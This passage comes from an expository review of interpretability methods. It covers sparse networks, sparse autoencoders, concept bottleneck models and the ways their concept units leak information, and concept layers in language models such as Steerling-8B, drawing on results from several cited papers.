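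In a model of a given size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the model less capable, as measured by its loss. Widening the layers while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed reduced both the loss and the size of the circuits. But Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Interpreting each circuit also took about a day of a researcher's time, and they chose circuits that looked simple.

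*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

### Five features per class

Some networks can be both narrow and sparse in the step that makes the final decision. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) changed only this step in an image classifier. Such a network usually calculates 2,048 features and uses all of them to score every class. *Take 5* kept 50 features and let each class use about five, because people can consider only about seven things at once.

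They first trained the whole network with an extra term in the loss that encouraged different features to respond to different parts of the image. Next, they selected the 50 most useful features and removed most of the connections to the classes. Finally, they retrained the earlier layers to suit the connections that remained. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the extra term used throughout.

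| Images | Classes | 2,048 features, all used | 2,048 features, five per class | 50 features, five per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-2011) | 200 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| Birds (NABirds) | 555 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 81.7 |
| Aircraft | 100 | 91.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| Cars | 196 | 93.6 | 93.3 | 92.0 |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from narrowing the layer. Limiting each class to five features lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and reducing the number of available features to 50 lowered it by another one to two and a half points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the ordinary network scored 76.1%, the sparse one 76.7% and the sparse, narrow one 72.8%.

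Fifty features are enough for 1,000 classes because there are more than two million ways to choose five features from 50. For the 200 kinds of bird, the final layer has about 1,000 connections to check instead of 409,600. Norrenbrock and colleagues matched several features, but not all, to attributes that people use to recognise birds. The layers that calculate the features are as hard to read as before.

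### Naming a feature and surveying a code

In these experiments, "readable" can mean either that a person can say what a given unit means or that a person can go through the whole code and know that nothing important is missing. Sparsity mainly helps people interpret individual units, while having few units makes it possible to check the whole code.

Reading all 4,096 features of Bricken and colleagues' code would take about 68 hours at one minute per feature, and reading the 12 million live features in Claude 3 Sonnet would take about 100 years of full-time work. Language models can write the descriptions much faster, but then someone has to trust automated scores, and near-random directions did almost as well as trained ones on that kind of score. Even a complete list would omit the part of the layer that the code fails to reconstruct.

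There is also no natural point to stop widening the code, since a wider one usually produces more features. A newer method that splits up a model's weights instead of its activations may be less sensitive to this choice. Shi and colleagues report that when Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) varied the number of available components eightfold in a small language model, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, which is still a long list.

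Some concepts are also hard to recognise from single units, however clear each unit is. Language models can represent the days of the week or a range of years as points on a curve. Bhalla and colleagues (2026, cited in Shi and colleagues' review) found that sparse autoencoders cover such curves with many units that each respond to a small region. When the curve represented years, some units responded to the last digit and others to the decade. A person could label each unit correctly without noticing that together they represent a curve.

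By contrast, a person can see all of a narrow code of one or two units on a single graph, as with the monkey's choices and the speech sounds. But a code that small would have to leave out or mix together most of a large language model's features.

People often need to read only the features that affect one decision. The person who corrected the profession classifier read 67 features and ignored thousands of others. This is enough to explain a known behaviour, but it cannot show that a model has no other worrying behaviour.

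## Whether layers trained on labelled concepts keep their meaning

Labels let people choose what the units mean before training, whereas with narrow layers and sparse autoencoders they have to work it out afterwards. If every picture of a disc came with its true size and brightness, we could train the first code unit to match the size and the second to match the brightness. The rotated code, whose units hold the sum and the difference, would then have a high loss. Labels therefore remove the freedom that makes unlabelled factors unidentifiable.

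In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a penalty for each unit that departs from its concept's label. The first part of the network, g, calculates the concepts from the input x, and the second part, f, calculates the answer from the concepts alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Only the training examples need concept labels.

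There are three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts from the input, while f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. The two parts are connected only after training.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and then f learns from the concepts that g predicts, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** both parts learn at once, and the loss is the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. If λ is small, g can distort the concepts to improve the answer.

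### Correcting a concept

Suppose a network grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, and its last step is

grade = 0.8 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs

where the two concepts are scores for the narrowing of the joint space and for bone spurs. For one X-ray, g gives a narrowing score of 1 and a spur score of 2, so the grade is 1.8. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0. The grade drops to 0.8 without any retraining.

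An ordinary network has no explicit spur score to change. Koh and colleagues point out that even if a linear classifier can predict the spur score from the network's activations, it is unclear how to change that score without changing anything else.

They tested the method on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten medical concepts and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. For comparison, they trained a standard network with an equally narrow layer but no concept labels. The knee figures are root-mean-square errors.

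| Network | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Using concept labels did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays. On the bird photos, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than six with the other two training schemes.

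The concept errors in the last row come from linear classifiers that Koh and colleagues trained to predict the concepts from the standard network. That network also had a narrow layer, with ten units for the knee task, but the concepts were harder to recover from it than from the network trained on concept labels. Removing the narrow layer barely changed the standard network's accuracy. In this comparison, the labels, much more than the narrow layer, made the concepts readable.

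Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with the birds, though a large gain required correcting several groups of related attributes. In these tests, the researchers assumed that the person making the corrections never makes a mistake.

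Independent training gave the best results when all ten knee concepts were corrected and slightly worse results when none were, as expected if f was trained only on true concepts. In a joint network with λ = 0.01, correcting the knee concepts slightly increased the error, so f was evidently using the labelled units for something other than what their labels described.

Concept layers can also help when backgrounds change between training and testing. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent networks. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so it appears against many backgrounds, and the background predicts the concept less well than it predicts the species. Koh and colleagues do not expect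 an arbitrary list of concepts to give the same benefit.

They also calculated when a short list should help a linear model. The input has d dimensions, there are k concepts, and the answer depends on the input only through them. The noise in the concepts has variance C, and the noise in the answer has variance Y. With many training examples, the avoidable error of an independent concept model, relative to that of a direct model, is at most:

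(Y × k/d + C) / (Y + C)

With 10 concepts, 100 input dimensions, C = 1 and Y = 9, this is 0.19. A narrow layer can therefore help a lot if people already know the right concepts and can label them accurately.

### What the exact value can carry

Each unit is trained to indicate its labelled concept, but its exact value can also carry other information. Researchers call this leakage.

Suppose a collection of birds is half sparrows and half crows, and none has a red wing. The unit for "has a red wing" outputs a probability of 0.08 for sparrows and 0.02 for crows, because brown is closer to red than black is. Both values correctly mean "no", but f can identify the species of every bird by checking whether the value is above 0.05. The unit therefore carries 1 bit of information about the species, although the true label carries none. If a person corrects both values to 0, the network can no longer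 tell the species apart.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) ran a real version of this test in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always false and could not help with the task. They first trained the concept units without the task, then trained a second network to do the task from the units' probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

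The probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", so it still indicates the image's position along some direction in the data. The first principal component alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy, and the "four" unit's values had a correlation of −0.72 with that component. Meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries also leaked information in this way, and the amount leaked increased with the number of concepts.

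Soft values make leakage possible even when g is trained without reference to the task. Joint training encourages leakage, because it optimises g to add whatever helps f. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) showed the difference in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by training knee networks with only one concept at a time. With the tenth concept, the error was 0.80 for a predictor given the radiologists' true values, 0.79 for the independent network, 0.75 for the sequential one and 0.44 for the joint one. The true concept alone could not support such an accurate grade, so the joint network's unit must have carried much more information than its label.

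When Margeloiu and colleagues used all ten concepts, the true concept values gave an error of 0.16, while the networks had errors of 0.42 to 0.44. The list of concepts was therefore good, and most of the networks' error came from predicting the concepts from the X-ray.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used methods that highlight the pixels a unit depends on. The "wing pattern" units responded to the whole bird, and "leg colour" predictions did not depend on the leg. The labels may have encouraged this, because Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attributes, so any part of the bird that identifies the species also predicts its leg colour. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that the highlighting methods may not suit concept models.

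### Hard answers, spare units and penalties

The most direct remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it to f. The sparrows and crows then get the same value, which removes the leak in that example. But rounding also discards uncertainty, since 0.55 and 0.95 both become "yes", and it doesn't always prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. Twenty such concepts can form more than a million patterns, enough to describe an image in some detail even if none of the concepts is relevant to it.

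Independent training instead fits f only to true concepts, so f cannot learn to use a hidden code in g's probabilities. Margeloiu and colleagues think it may be the only one of the three schemes that works as intended. However, Koh and colleagues found that it was less accurate on birds.

Another idea is to add unlabelled units to carry information missing from the list of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent random numbers, x, y and z. The concepts were the signs of the numbers, and the task was to predict whether at least two were positive. They scored each network by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Someone who knows only the signs of x and y has to guess in a quarter of these comparisons, so their best possible score is 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875.

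A joint network with labelled units for x and y, but none for z, scored 0.999. Each of its two units also predicted the sign of z moderately well. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabelled unit, it did not consistently encode z, and sometimes it contained information about x and y. Even with labels for all three concepts, the units still mixed some information. Forcing the units to be uncorrelated did not solve the problem either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

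*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) therefore proposes an information bottleneck penalty on whatever a unit encodes beyond its own concept. It describes rounding as an improvised version of the same restriction. It also warns that concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a whole vector to gain accuracy, may leak more information than ordinary concept models.

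Measurements in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) support that warning. One measure of leakage is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than the true concept does. It was 0.052 for an ordinary concept model and 0.098 for one with vectors, though each figure comes from a single training run. A third design scored 0.002, but only because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, which makes its low leakage score useless.

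Other tests can also miss leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a network's accuracy exceeds the best possible using the true concepts. By this definition, leakage in the odd-or-even test would be 19 percentage points. But a network that predicts its concepts badly can leak and still score below that limit, and the measure is then zero.

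*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the answer and compares how well their true values and their predicted values predict the answer. The paper gives the example of a "young" unit that encodes the name of a basketball team. Such a unit can still be accurate about age, so checking its accuracy would not reveal that it encodes the team name.

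*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concepts so that they no longer mean anything. A model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than chance. One popular type of model, whose concept labels come from an image-and-text network instead of people, leaked strongly because its last layer could predict the category from the exact activations, regardless of what the concepts meant. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

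### Concept layers in language models

The concepts behind a piece of text are much harder to list than those behind a knee X-ray. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to propose concepts for each category in four text-classification tasks, which gave 208 to 476 concepts per task. Another model scored each text's similarity to each concept, and these scores served as labels.

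The resulting classifiers were between 1 and 5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues corrected the labels by setting a concept's score to zero whenever the text belonged to a different category from the concept. This brought accuracy to within about half a point of the ordinary classifier's on two tasks and slightly above it on the other two.

This correction makes the concept labels depend on the answer the network is meant to predict. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, its label is zero for a positive review that complains about the price. The unit is therefore trained to detect something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". When Sun and colleagues switched that unit off, the prediction changed from negative to positive for 2,726 reviews, and a separate language model judged that 79% of them mentioned high prices. The rest may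 be errors by that model, or the unit may also have represented general negativity.

For text generation, Sun and colleagues added a concept layer to Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The concepts were the categories of each dataset, such as world, sport, business and technology news. These are too few to determine the next word, so the team added an unlabelled layer alongside the concept layer. To keep the concepts out of the unlabelled layer, they trained a linear classifier to detect them there and trained the layer to make the classifier fail.

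Without the adversarial training, the model's output could depend very little on its concept units. Setting one of 14 topic units to a high value produced text on the right topic 21% of the time, compared with 76% after the adversarial training. The text was less fluent than an ordinary model's on three of the four datasets, as measured with another language model, although Sun and colleagues consider the differences small. The adversarial training also removes only information that a linear classifier can find.

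The largest attempt of this kind is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. It also has eight billion parameters, but Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026) trained it with a concept layer from the start, on 1.35 trillion tokens. An automated system extracted more than 33,000 named concepts from millions of documents and labelled the training text passage by passage. The layer also has about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the model learns on its own.

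Such a layer is wide rather than narrow. In a smaller test version, the layer before it had 2,304 units, while the named and unnamed concepts together number about 135,000. By the end of training, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active per token, so the layer resembles a sparse autoencoder in which people have named a quarter of the units.

The concept layer splits the activations, h, into three parts:

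h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The remainder is the part of h that the concepts don't reproduce, so the three parts always add up to h. The final step therefore receives everything it would have without the concept layer. Training randomly drops some of the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it, but doesn't force the information to pass through the concepts.

Madsen and colleagues report that the concepts supplied 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the model's predictions, and the remainder supplied 12.4%. The 87.6% combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much the named ones contributed. If the named concepts contributed 1, the unnamed ones 6 and the remainder 1, the score would be 87.5%, even though the named concepts supplied only one eighth of the total. When they removed the remainder from the smaller version, its accuracy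 at choosing sensible endings for passages fell from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%.

It is hard to isolate how much the concepts reduce accuracy. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks, well below the 52% to 55% of the three best models in that comparison. Madsen and colleagues compared smaller models trained with and without the concept layer, and conclude that the reduction does not grow with model size. They accept that the trend probably looks too favourable, because the fixed list of concepts overloaded the smallest models.

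They took several steps against leakage. Early in training, the final step received the true labels instead of the predicted concepts, as in independent training. They then cut the share of true labels to one half and finally to zero, to match how the model would be used. They also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed concepts, but the overlap rose sharply late in the main training run. Later changes reduced it by 19%. The penalty detects only linear overlap, and none of the four measures of interpretability tests whether a named unit's exact value carries information beyond its concept.

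The names have some connection to what the units do. A language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words that the concept made more likely, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5. But labelling a unit was not enough to make it a reliable control, even in a model designed around its labels. After the main training run, adding a concept's direction to the activations often damaged the text, and some less common concepts did not respond at any strength. Extra training on such additions improved both control and fluency.

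### When the list is incomplete

Suppose the discs are labelled by size but not by brightness. A single unit whose value is rounded to one of a few sizes would lose the brightness, while an unrounded unit could encode it in the least significant digits. A second, unlabelled unit could represent brightness alone, but it could just as well represent a mixture of brightness and size, which is the problem the labels were meant to solve.

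The same choice arises in real concept models. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a strict concept layer may discard useful information outside the listed concepts. A side path preserves that information, but Koh and colleagues warn that it may also carry the listed concepts. If a radiologist then corrected the bone-spur score, the network's prediction could still depend on the detected spur through the side path.

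Training on labels ties each unit to a known concept that people can check and change, which narrowness alone does not do. Labels don't stop the unit from carrying other information as well; that requires rounding, independent training or an explicit penalty. These remedies work best when the list of concepts is nearly complete, as it was for knee grading, where doctors use the same ten concepts to decide the grade. Even with 33,000 named concepts, the language model still depended on unnamed concepts and on a remainder that neither set captured.

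A concept list can also come from what a network has already learned. *AnyBottle* (2026) takes a large pool of concepts from a sparse autoencoder and keeps only those a task needs. People don't have to label the concepts in advance, but they do have to interpret them afterwards.
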